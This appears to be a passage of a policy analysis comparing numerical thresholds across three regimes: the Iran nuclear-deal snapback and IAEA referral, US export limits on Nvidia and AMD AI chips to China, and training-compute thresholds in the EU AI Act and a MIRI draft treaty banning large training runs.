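The argument about participation resembles the one the E3 used against the United States in 2020, but the United States had announced that it was leaving the deal. The E3 never announced a withdrawal, and Iran negotiated with them in 2021 and 2022 over restoring the deal. If breaking a commitment were enough to end a state's participation, each side could disqualify the other by accusing it of a breach, and nobody had the authority to decide which accusation was right.

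Russia also made a stronger objection, that the E3 had not exhausted the dispute procedure. Under the deal, a complaining state was expected to try to exhaust the procedure before going to the Council, but the participants had extended the January 2020 talks indefinitely instead of completing it. Security Council Report writes that the E3 suspended the process. The E3 answered that they had convened the Joint Commission many times, including at ministerial level, and had gone far beyond the required 35 days.

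The British representative also relied on the wording of Resolution 2231. Its snapback paragraph requires only a notification from a participant that believes there is significant non-performance. Another paragraph merely "encourages" the participants to use the dispute procedure. The British position was therefore stronger on the text of the resolution, even if Russia had a fair complaint about the procedure in the deal.

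China put more weight on who broke the deal first. Its representative said the American withdrawal had deprived Iran of its economic benefits and left it "with no choice" but to scale back compliance, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. This is a serious argument about fairness, but the snapback text did not make the sanctions depend on who broke the deal first.

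States also disagreed about whether Iran had met the E3's conditions during the 30 days. On 9 September Iran and the IAEA signed an agreement in Cairo on resuming inspections, which Russia presented as serious progress. France replied that Iran had still not resumed cooperation in practice or disclosed where its highly enriched uranium was.

### Two votes in September

On 19 September 2025 the Council voted on the resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted for it, nine members voted against, and Guyana and South Korea abstained. The resolution needed nine votes in favour and received four, so it would have failed even if no member had a veto.

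A week later Russia and China proposed extending the deal and Resolution 2231 until 18 April 2026. The Council rejected the proposal by the same margin, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan*. The six old resolutions came back into force at 8 p.m. New York time on 27 September.

The Russian representative told the Council, "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback." Russia held that Resolution 2231 would simply expire on 18 October. The negotiators had ensured that a veto could not block the return of the sanctions, but they could not make Russia and China apply them. Before the votes, some analysts had suggested that the two countries could obstruct the committee and expert panel meant to oversee the sanctions.

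### The IAEA's separate finding

Iran also has a safeguards agreement with the IAEA, as the NPT requires. It obliges Iran to declare its nuclear material and let inspectors verify it, and it would apply even if the nuclear deal had never existed. The IAEA's 35-country Board of Governors can find a state in non-compliance with such an agreement and report it to the Security Council.

On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance. According to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, the finding concerned Iran's failure to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites, which the agency had investigated for years. It did not concern the deal's limits on enrichment or uranium stocks, and the E3 did not need it to use snapback.

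Reporting Iran to the Council required a second decision, which the Board took on 9 September 2026. The vote was 23 to 3, with Russia, China and Niger against and eight abstentions. By then the Board was also concerned about Iran's refusal to admit inspectors to the sites that Israel and the United States had bombed, and in June 2026 it had told Iran to declare its remaining enriched uranium. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) dates the finding of non-compliance to June 2026, but the September resolution cites the finding of 12 June 2025.

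| | Nuclear deal | Safeguards agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Who declares a breach | Any participant state | The IAEA Board, by vote |
| What they have to judge | "Significant non-performance" | "Non-compliance" |
| Main complaint | Enrichment, stockpile, centrifuges and monitoring | Unexplained uranium traces, and later the lack of access |
| Formal steps | Notification on 28 August 2025 | Finding on 12 June 2025, referral on 9 September 2026 |
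| What follows | Sanctions return unless the Council votes to keep them lifted | The Council may adopt new measures |
| Can Russia or China veto this? | No | Yes |

Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) reports that Iran's foreign ministry blamed any non-compliance on the American and Israeli attacks. Iran's ambassador to the IAEA said that Iran could not give inspectors safe access to the bombed sites. This is a reasonable reply to some of the complaints about access, but not to the June 2025 finding, which came before the attacks and concerned much older events.

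The Board had last reported Iran to the Council in 2006, and the Council then adopted sanctions. In 2026 new sanctions looked unlikely because Russia and China opposed the referral. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a conflict-research organisation, called the referral "an exercise in futility" in Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

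### War and the loss of inspections

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities on 13 June 2025, the day after the Board's finding, and the United States joined the attacks. The strikes hit Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan. In late June Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA under a new law, citing safety concerns and the agency's failure to condemn the attacks. Inspectors therefore lost access about two months before the E3 notified the Council.

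Inspectors did not lose all access at first. By November 2025 they had returned to several facilities that the attacks had not damaged, according to Qazinform's *IAEA reports progress as inspectors resume work in Iran*. A second war began on 28 February 2026 with American and Israeli strikes that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and again hit nuclear sites.

If the E3 had restored the sanctions in 2020, Iran might have accepted a settlement, but it might also have left the NPT or expanded its programme sooner. Iran had kept enriching uranium while the six resolutions were in force before the deal, which gives some reason to doubt that restoring the sanctions earlier would have prevented any of this. The timing of the first Israeli attack does not show that the Board's finding prompted it.

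On 13 November 2026 the IAEA reported that its inspectors had visited the Bushehr power plant in September but had no access to other facilities, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Two days later Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said inspectors could not return to the damaged sites until the war had ended permanently and Iran's conditions had been met. He suggested the agency probably wanted to learn how well American weapons had worked, as La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026) reports.

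The IAEA's last estimate of Iran's uranium enriched to 60 percent, from before the June 2025 attacks, was 440.9 kg, enough for about ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. The agency believes more than 200 kg remains at one site, but it has not been able to check. Its head, Rafael Grossi, told the Council in October 2026 that the agency had seen no sign of Iran repairing or rebuilding the damaged facilities. On 18 November he said that without access it could not report on whether Iran was carrying out the Council's resolutions, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*.

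## AI chips designed to fit export-control limits

The limits on AI chip exports to China are American rules for companies, not a treaty, so the United States can change them without anyone's consent and China cannot breach them. The companies that design chips to fit the limits want sales, not a military advantage. The case still matters for AI agreements because it shows how designers respond to a numerical limit on AI and how a regulator responds in turn. Both have moved quickly. American officials rewrote their chip limits after one year, while the naval powers took eight years to revise their cruiser limit.

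### The limits of October 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses exports for the US Commerce Department, began with letters. In late August 2022 it notified Nvidia and AMD, the leading American designers of AI chips, of limits on some of their exports, according to Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022). A general rule followed on 7 October. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a chip needed a licence for export to China if it met both of these conditions:

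- It could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more, counting all its connections except those to working memory.
- Its processing performance was 4,800 or more. This figure is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation.

The Bureau reviewed most applications under a presumption of denial, so the company usually could not sell a chip that needed a licence.

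Multiplying by the number of bits makes scores comparable across number sizes, because a chip can typically do twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is 312 × 16 = 4,992, which is 4 percent above the limit. Its direct link to other Nvidia chips runs at exactly 600 GB/s. The Bureau seems to have based both limits on the A100, much as the Washington negotiators based theirs on the largest cruisers of the day.

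The Bureau used the highest figures the manufacturer claimed in a manual or brochure. It excluded the common exaggeration of quoting a doubled speed that applies only when the chip can skip zeros in the data. The doubled speed would have given the A100 a score of 9,984. Relying on self-reported numbers was a weakness in the naval treaty, but it is less of one here, because a company that understates its chip's speed will have trouble selling it and customers can run their own tests.

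### The A800 and the H800

Because a chip needed a licence only if it met both conditions, a designer could avoid the rule by changing one feature. In late 2022 Nvidia introduced the A800, an A100 with the link slowed from 600 to 400 GB/s. In 2023 it introduced the H800, a version of its newer and much faster H100 with the link slowed from 900 to 400 GB/s. The H800 could calculate as fast as the H100, except in a kind of high-precision arithmetic that AI seldom uses. It needed no licence because of its slower link, even though it scored 15,832, more than three times the 4,800 limit.

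A slower link hinders training because large models are trained on thousands of chips that must keep exchanging intermediate results, and chips sit idle while they wait for data. Engineers can reduce the waiting by dividing the work so that the chips exchange less data, or by sending data while the chips calculate. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. The slower link made hardly any difference to running a finished model small enough to fit on one chip.

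Neither chip was especially close to the limit on data exchange. The Bureau also counted a chip's ordinary connection to its server, which adds 64 GB/s for the A800 and 128 GB/s for the H800. That puts the A800 at about 464 GB/s, 23 percent below the limit, and the H800 at about 528 GB/s, 12 percent below. They are examples of threshold-hugging because Nvidia preserved nearly all the computing power that the rule was supposed to keep out of China.

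### The limits of October 2023

The Bureau revised the rule a year later. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* says the purpose was to stop Nvidia and others from selling chips "engineered to fall just below" the earlier limits. Hughes Hubbard's *U.S. Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security Rule Regarding Advanced Computing* explains that the Bureau dropped link speed as a measure, so a score of 4,800 was now enough to require a licence. The revised rule therefore covered both the A800 and the H800.

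The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) also clarified the performance measure and named it total processing performance. Companies had complained that the 2022 rule used the word "operations" without defining it, and that the industry had no consistent definition.

If the rule had limited only performance, a designer could have stayed under the limit by selling buyers more, smaller chips. *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment* describes a second measure the Bureau added to prevent this. The measure, called performance density, is total processing performance divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. If Nvidia had cut the H100 design into quarters, each piece would have scored 3,958, below the 4,800 limit, but its density would still have been 19.4, the same as the whole chip's.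 Under the new rule, a chip needed a licence if it scored at least 1,600 and had a density of at least 5.92. To avoid both limits with H100 technology, Nvidia would have had to sell pieces scoring less than 1,600, and a buyer would have needed ten of them to match one H100.

The Bureau then set lower limits for a second tier of chips, which Covington's *US Expands October 7, 2022 Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2023) describes as less powerful but still usable for training large AI systems. Export Compliance Daily gives the two ranges:

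- total processing performance from 2,400 up to 4,800, with a density from 1.6 up to 5.92
- total processing performance of 1,600 or more, with a density from 3.2 up to 5.92

*Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (Squire Patton Boggs, 2023) describes a new exception, Notified Advanced Computing, that companies could use for some chips near the limits. They had to notify the Bureau before shipping to China, and the Bureau could then allow the sale or ask for a licence application. This resembled a tolerance band because a borderline chip led to a review rather than near-certain refusal.

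### The H20

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored 2,368, which was 1.3 percent below the 2,400 threshold at which a chip with its density would have needed a licence. Its density of 2.9 was about 9 percent below the 3.2 limit for chips scoring under 2,400. Because the rules no longer limited link speed, Nvidia gave the H20 the full 900 GB/s link of the H100. The H20 also had more and faster memory than the H100.

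The table lists specifications for the versions with the fastest links, as published by Nvidia or reported by the trade press. A terabyte (TB) is 1,000 gigabytes.

| Chip | Sold in China | Total processing performance | Link (GB/s) | Density | Memory | Licence needed under 2022 limits? | Under 2023 limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | Until 2022 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | 80 GB at 2.0 TB/s | Yes | Yes |
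| A800 | 2022–2023 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | 80 GB at 2.0 TB/s | No | Yes |
| H100 | Not openly | 15,832 | 900 | 19.4 | 80 GB at 3.35 TB/s | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 2023 | 15,832 | 400 | 19.4 | 80 GB at 3.35 TB/s | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2024–2025 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | 96 GB at 4.0 TB/s | No | No |
| H200 | 2026, by licence | 15,832 | 900 | 19.4 | 141 GB at 4.8 TB/s | Yes | Yes |

The H20 was a poor chip for conventional training, which depends mainly on calculation speed. It ran at 15 percent of the H100's speed, so a buyer needed nearly seven H20s, plus extra servers and electricity, to match one H100. A buyer with enough money could still do this because the rule limited the performance of each chip but not the number of chips. Limits on total training compute apply to all the computation used to train a model, however many chips perform it.

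To produce each word or part of a word, a chip running a model has to read the whole model from memory. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 70 GB. The H20 can read that in 17.5 milliseconds and the H100 in 20.9, while the arithmetic takes the H20 only about half a millisecond. For a single user, the H20 should therefore be about a fifth faster than the H100, which the United States would not let China buy. The advantage shrinks when a chip serves many users at once, because they share each reading of the memory but each user adds more arithmetic. By this rough calculation, which ignores the memory taken up by each conversation, the H20 falls behind at around 44 simultaneous users.

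Neither rule limited memory speed, and the 2022 rule expressly excluded connections to memory. This omission mattered more after the H20 went on sale, as developers began to build models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Developers trained these models partly by having them produce many attempted solutions, so fast memory became useful in training as well.

### A letter about one product

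In April 2025 the American government told Nvidia by letter that it now needed a licence to export the H20 to China, even though the chip was below every published limit. Nvidia told investors that the requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory speed, its link speed or a combination of the two. The numerical rule had not restricted these features. Officials justified the requirement by the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer.

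Product-specific letters of this kind depend on officials' judgement. American export regulations let the Bureau tell a company that a particular item needs a licence because of how someone might use it, even if the item is under the numerical limits. The Bureau used such letters in August 2022, before it had a general rule, and the government used one in 2025 to require a licence without changing the rule.

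The main argument for a letter is speed. In 2023 a company asked the Bureau for longer notice of new rules, and the Bureau replied that a six-month delay in 2022 would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile parts for supercomputers and buy chip-making equipment. A letter that takes effect at once prevents that, but it also puts the whole burden of the change on the company. RTTNews' *Nvidia Resumes H200 Chip Production For China After Receiving Purchase Orders* (2026) reports that Nvidia disclosed a $5.5 billion charge.

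Three months after stopping H20 shipments to China, the US government assured Nvidia that they could resume, as Becher reports in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (2025).

### Licences for the H200

In December 2025, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 calculates as fast as the H100 and has better memory, and Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* describes it as fully capable of training large modern models. Its score is more than three times the main limit and nearly seven times the H20's. Eight months earlier, the government had stopped sales of the H20, even though that chip met the limits.

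The H200 still needed a licence, but in January 2026 the Bureau replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for it, AMD's MI325X and similar chips. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. Exports to China could not exceed half the quantity that went to American customers, or reduce the production capacity available to them. An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, buyers had to screen their own customers, and the government collected a 25 percent tariff as the chips passed through the country.

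The government's first licence, in February, covered only a small number of chips, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia gets US licence for small amount of H200 chip exports*. By May it had cleared ten Chinese companies. Over the six months to May, it approved the export of 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips out of 3.4 million requested, according to records that a congressional committee released in November (Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026)). That is only about a quarter, but still a very large number for a chip that the Bureau would have refused by default a year earlier.

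Many of the chips went no further than Hong Kong. China's government was encouraging its companies to buy Chinese processors, and Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* reports that approved buyers held back after official guidance. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November for permission to enter mainland China. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. On 17 November it said it had stopped shipping them, without explaining why.

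### Counting rented chips together

Chinese companies could also rent American chips in other countries. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded by limiting the total they could rent. Its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the aim was to keep companies from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries.

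Under the new rule, described in National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre that gives a Chinese-owned company access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts that at about 750 H100s or H200s. Designing a weaker chip no longer helps much to stay under the limit, because the performance of all the covered chips is added together.

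A customer could still try to rent 700 chips in each of several data centres. The Bureau anticipated this by counting together the chips in "linked" data centres, meaning those that share computing resources or workloads. Disputes over the limit are therefore likely to be about whether two sites are linked. The Bureau also kept the discretion to require a licence where the limit does not apply, by telling a company that particular items pose an unacceptable risk.

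### Compliance or circumvention

Nvidia broke no rule by designing the A800, the H800 or the H20. It can also argue that weaker chips were what the Bureau wanted. If the US government had wanted to stop all AI chip sales to China, it could have banned them. By publishing limits, the Bureau told companies what they could still sell, and it said at the time that it was trying not to interfere unduly with ordinary trade. The slower link fits this argument quite well, since the Bureau was worried about supercomputers, which need fast connections between chips.

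The H800 is hard to defend on these grounds. The stated purpose of the 2022 rule included limiting China's ability to develop AI, and the H800 gave Chinese developers the full calculating speed of the best American chip. In 2023 the Bureau concluded that chips below the old limits "were still useful for training advanced AI with military applications". Nvidia had complied with the rule but largely defeated its purpose. The fault lay mostly in the drafting, because the rule covered only chips that met both conditions, so a chip with a very high score on one was exempt if its score on the other was modest.

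The H20 is a more borderline case. It calculated 85 percent more slowly than the H100, a substantial concession that came close to what the Bureau had asked for in 2023. But it was good at running models, a use that became more important after the Bureau wrote the rule. The Bureau had said in 2023 that it might need to re-evaluate the limits over time. It could have done so by adding a measure of memory speed, as it had added one of density that year.

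The specifications of Nvidia's H20 were public, so officials did not have to uncover hidden performance above the limits before responding. They waited more than a year after the details became public, which suggests that the delay came from deciding what to do rather than from a lack of evidence.

### What discretion cost

A company needs two or three years to develop a chip, so it has to know the limits well in advance. Nvidia designed the H20 to fit the published limits, then lost the right to sell it when the government sent a letter. It regained that right three months later, although neither the chip nor the limits had changed. A designer who expects such letters may leave a wider margin below the limit next time, which would be a benefit of regulators' discretion. But it may equally conclude that precise compliance gives it no protection, and lobby instead.

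Numerical limits were not very predictable either. The A800 was legal for about a year before the Bureau rewrote the rule. But the revised rule applied to every company and stated the new limits, so AMD could work out from the text which of its chips it could sell. Other designers could learn much less from the H20 letter.

Officials' discretion also opened the controls to bargaining. The H200 decision followed a meeting between Trump and Chinese leader Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. A congressional committee's summary of testimony by Nvidia's top lawyer suggests that the buyers took part too. According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026), the Commerce Department showed Nvidia its draft conditions for the H200, Nvidia asked Alibaba and ByteDance for comments, and the lawyer passed on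 their position to American agencies. Nobody has established whether the department adopted any changes the companies suggested.

Trade talks may also have slowed enforcement. In November 2026, Trump suggested that his commerce secretary might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips to China, to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing (ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026)). China threatened countermeasures after the new rule on rented chips, and it had further leverage because its suspension of a ban on exporting several critical minerals to the United States was about to expire (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*).

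None of this proves that the United States traded chips for concessions. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, defended the H200 decision as a policy judgement, saying that controls should evolve with technology and that sales would strengthen the American industry. Supporters also argue that excluding Nvidia gives Huawei, its main Chinese rival, a protected home market where it can improve. These are ordinary reasons for changing a policy. But case-by-case licensing makes it hard for outsiders to tell which reasons decided a case, and it gives a foreign government an incentive to keep asking for approvals.

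A numerical limit alone would not have prevented such bargaining, because the same officials can rewrite the number. Members of Congress have therefore tried to limit those officials' discretion. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that, as of early December 2026, the AI Overwatch Act was due to be added to the annual defence bill. The act would bar sales to China of chips as capable as Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. Trump has suggested allowing those sales in two or three years, once the chips are no longer the most advanced (CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*), so the ban could expire before then.

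## Training-compute limits in AI law and draft treaties

American chip rules limit the hardware that Chinese buyers can get. Lawmakers can also limit how developers use their hardware, based on the number of calculations (FLOP) that go into training a model. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and several groups have proposed treaties that would ban training above a fixed total.

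A company that exceeds the EU threshold takes on extra duties but may continue training. The proposed treaties would bind states and prohibit training above their limits. No state has adopted any of them, so for now one can judge them only on their wording and arithmetic.

### Why lawmakers count calculations

A limit on what a model can do would address lawmakers' concerns more directly than a limit on training compute. But according to *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), nobody knows a model's capabilities until it exists, and by then it may be impossible to contain. MIRI is an American research group that wants to halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people at every cognitive task.

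Developers can estimate training compute before they start, because training takes long planning and companies have to reserve chips in advance. *Recital 112*, an explanatory paragraph of the AI Act reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, gives this as a reason for expecting companies to notify regulators early.

The European Commission (2025) describes two ways to estimate training compute in its guidelines on the Act. The hardware-based approach multiplies the number of chips by the training time, the chips' top speed and the share of that speed they achieve in practice. An Nvidia H100 can perform 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. If 10,000 of them run for 30 days at 40 percent of that speed, they perform about 1.03 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the EU threshold of 10²⁵. At 35 percent they perform about 9.0 × 10²⁴, just under it. The developer can find the true percentage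 in its records, but an outsider usually has to guess.

The architecture-based approach starts from the design of the model. For an ordinary language model, engineers count about six operations per parameter for every token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 16 trillion tokens of data therefore needs

6 × (100 × 10⁹) × (16 × 10¹²) = 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

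The developer chooses both numbers before training begins, so it could aim 4 percent below the EU figure if it wanted to.

MIRI says that inspectors can check total compute by monitoring the chips, and that compute rises with the cost of training. But it concedes that compute is only a rough guide to capability. A smaller training run with better data can produce a better model, and researchers understand much less about the effect of compute used after the initial training or when running the finished model. By one estimate that MIRI cites, the compute needed to reach a given capability falls to about a third of its previous level each year, so a fixed limit allows more capable models over time.

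### The EU's 10²⁵ presumption

The AI Act puts basic duties on companies that provide general-purpose models. The European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language or certain other outputs, such as images from text. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include risks to safety, risks to fundamental rights, and loss of control over a model.

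A model belongs to this advanced group if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced general-purpose models. Regulators have discretion in applying this standard, using benchmarks and other tools. The Act also sets a numerical threshold. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its cumulative training compute is greater than 10²⁵ FLOP. This threshold stays fixed unless someone changes it, even as the standard rises with improvements in the best models.

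Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111* explains that the "cumulative" total covers all activities meant to improve a model before its release, including initial training, later fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data. Moving work from one stage to another therefore does not reduce a developer's total.

Companies also build on each other's models, and the Commission's guidelines cover when a modified model counts as a new one. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), the Commission assesses case by case whether the modification makes a "significant change". It generally presumes a significant change if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used for the original model. If the original took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a company could use up to 10²⁵ FLOP to modify it before the presumption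 applied.

Original developers often keep their training compute secret, so the guidelines also set fixed thresholds. The *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* from artificialintelligenceact.eu gives these as a third of 10²³ FLOP for general-purpose models and a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for models with systemic risk. For an original model trained with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the relative rule allows six times as much added compute as the fixed threshold does.

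A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the figure or learning that it will, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*. With the notification, it can contest the presumption by arguing that its model, because of specific characteristics, exceptionally presents no systemic risk. If the Commission has designated the model as a systemic risk, the provider can request a reassessment if it has objective, detailed and new reasons, according to The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.52*.

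The Commission can also designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the advanced group. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. *AI Act Documents*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists the criteria, which include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the data, the training compute and the kinds of input and output the model handles. A developer that stops at 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP could therefore still face the extra duties. The American government used a similar power when it required a licence for the H20 chip, but the Commission has to work from published criteria and its decision does not stop sales.

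The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes 10²⁵ FLOP as an initial threshold, chosen to capture the most advanced models. The law requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The version of the Act dated 27 July 2026 still set it at 10²⁵.

### Do developers stop just short?

Threshold-hugging under the EU law would show up as a group of models trained with slightly less than 10²⁵ FLOP. No developer is publicly known to have kept a model just below that threshold to avoid the extra duties.

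The few available figures do not suggest that developers are keeping training compute just below the threshold. MIRI puts the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10²⁴, or 40 and 50 percent of the EU figure. The H20, by comparison, scored 1.3 percent below the limit it was designed to fit. Other causes can explain why these two models are relatively small. DeepSeek had limited access to the best chips, and OpenAI published its model for others to run on their own hardware, which favours a small design.

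Even a clear cluster of models just below a compute threshold would be hard to interpret. Developers choose the size of a training run to suit their budgets and chips, and a popular size might happen to fall just below the threshold. Similarly, American planners were designing 10,000-ton cruisers before the Washington treaty set that limit. Researchers trying to show that a law caused the clustering would want to see it appear after the law took effect, or to find a company's own records of the decision.

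AI developers also have less incentive to stay below the threshold than Nvidia did. Nvidia would have lost its Chinese sales if its chip had passed the limit. An AI developer that passes 10²⁵ FLOP has to do more paperwork and testing, while one that stays below gives up some capability and may face designation anyway. A company competing to build the best model in the world therefore has little reason to stay below. Doing so makes more sense for a smaller company whose planned model would only narrowly exceed the threshold.

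### A draft ban above 10²⁴

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty for MIRI that goes much further. A coalition led by the United States and China would halt the development of more capable general AI, perhaps for decades. The draft has four main numerical limits:

| What the limit covers | Level | Effect |
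|---|---|---|
| A training run | Above 10²² FLOP | The party must report it in advance and get approval |
| Further training of an existing model | Above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |
| A training run | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| A group of AI chips | More than the equivalent of 16 H100s | The party must declare it and keep it in a monitored facility |

The ban would apply above 10²⁴ FLOP, a level that developers had already passed. As of mid-2025, Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above it. People could go on using these models. Many of the developers had published the parameters, and nobody could recall the copies, so the draft instead uses a 10²³ FLOP limit to restrict further training of them.

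Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses. Nobody knows how much compute it would take to create a superintelligence, and they chose a low limit because they consider setting it too high far worse than setting it too low. MIRI estimates that a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would cost around a million dollars.

The draft also counts 8-bit operations more strictly than the American chip rules, which count each one as half a 16-bit operation. The draft uses either the total number of operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. An 8-bit operation therefore counts in full, so developers can't fit more operations under the limit by using 8-bit numbers.

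The limit on chips supports the limits on training, because small groups of chips are slow. An H100 working on 8-bit numbers has a top speed of about 1,978 trillion operations per second. Scher and colleagues assume that it achieves half of this, which they call realistic but optimistic. Sixteen chips then perform 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, and the time to reach each limit follows by division:

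- 10²² FLOP takes about 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days.
- 10²³ FLOP takes 73 days.
- 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 730 days.

A person with 16 undeclared chips could pass the monitoring level in just over a week, but would need two years of continuous running to reach the 10²⁴ ban on new models. MIRI says a run that long would be unprecedented and that someone might detect it. The draft's hardware limit does much less to enforce the 10²³ ban on existing models, which the same chips would reach in 73 days, an ordinary length for a training run.

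A group of chips also exceeds the limit if its total memory is more than 1,280 gigabytes, the amount in 16 H100s. The American performance limits did not cover memory. Under a performance limit alone, an owner could keep 106 H20s without declaring them, but the memory limit reduces the maximum to 13.

It is doubtful that anyone could enforce a limit of 16 chips. Scher and colleagues think that inspectors could easily find data centres with 100,000 chips, and probably those with 10,000, but that finding those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. MIRI concedes in its later explanation that a group of 16 chips probably cannot be reliably monitored.

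### Who would decide on a violation

Scher and colleagues defend numerical caps as a way to prevent disputes over wording, and cite the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests as a precedent. That limit did prevent such disputes, but it led to years of argument over measurement. Measurement should be easier for declared training, because inspectors would be on site. Before any run above 10²² FLOP, a party would have to submit its code, its data and an estimate of the total compute. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run in writing, and a technical body could pause it later if the model showed worrying capabilities. For declared training, the threshold mostly determines when this case-by-case review begins.

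The compute limits would matter more for undeclared training. Under the draft's dispute procedure, a party that suspects a violation notifies the accused party, which must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and give an explanation within 5 days. If that fails, the matter goes to an Executive Council, whose only initial members are the United States and China. If the council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, require the party to give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend stronger measures.

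The council in the MIRI draft acts by consensus, with no exception for an accused member. The United States or China could apparently block a finding against itself, or a challenge inspection, which also needs the council's consensus. A formal breach declaration is realistic only against countries outside the council. Under snapback, by contrast, no veto could protect Iran.

But a party may take "Protective Actions" without the council's finding if it has credible evidence that another state is working towards superintelligence in violation of the limits. These actions can go as far as sabotage and military strikes. They must be necessary and proportionate, and except in emergencies a state should first try milder measures such as sanctions. The council reviews the action afterwards, again by consensus. Scher and colleagues hope that the short deadlines will persuade states to wait for a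 ruling, but admit that no agreement can stop a state from acting in what it sees as its own defence.

The draft applies this severe response even to a very small excess. Any AI development that breaks the training limits without authorisation "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". Read literally, that covers an unauthorised run of 1.01 × 10²⁴ FLOP, although inspectors might approve a run of 0.99 × 10²⁴ under the same draft. The proportionality requirement should rule out an attack over a 1 percent excess, but the draft has no tolerance band and does not scale the response to the size of the excess.

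One provision softens this by giving a government a way to correct a company's overshoot without a dispute. A party that discovers a run above the limits within its own territory must report and stop it, and the run may resume only if the technical body agrees. The technical body can also authorise larger runs for purposes it considers safe, such as medical technology or self-driving cars.

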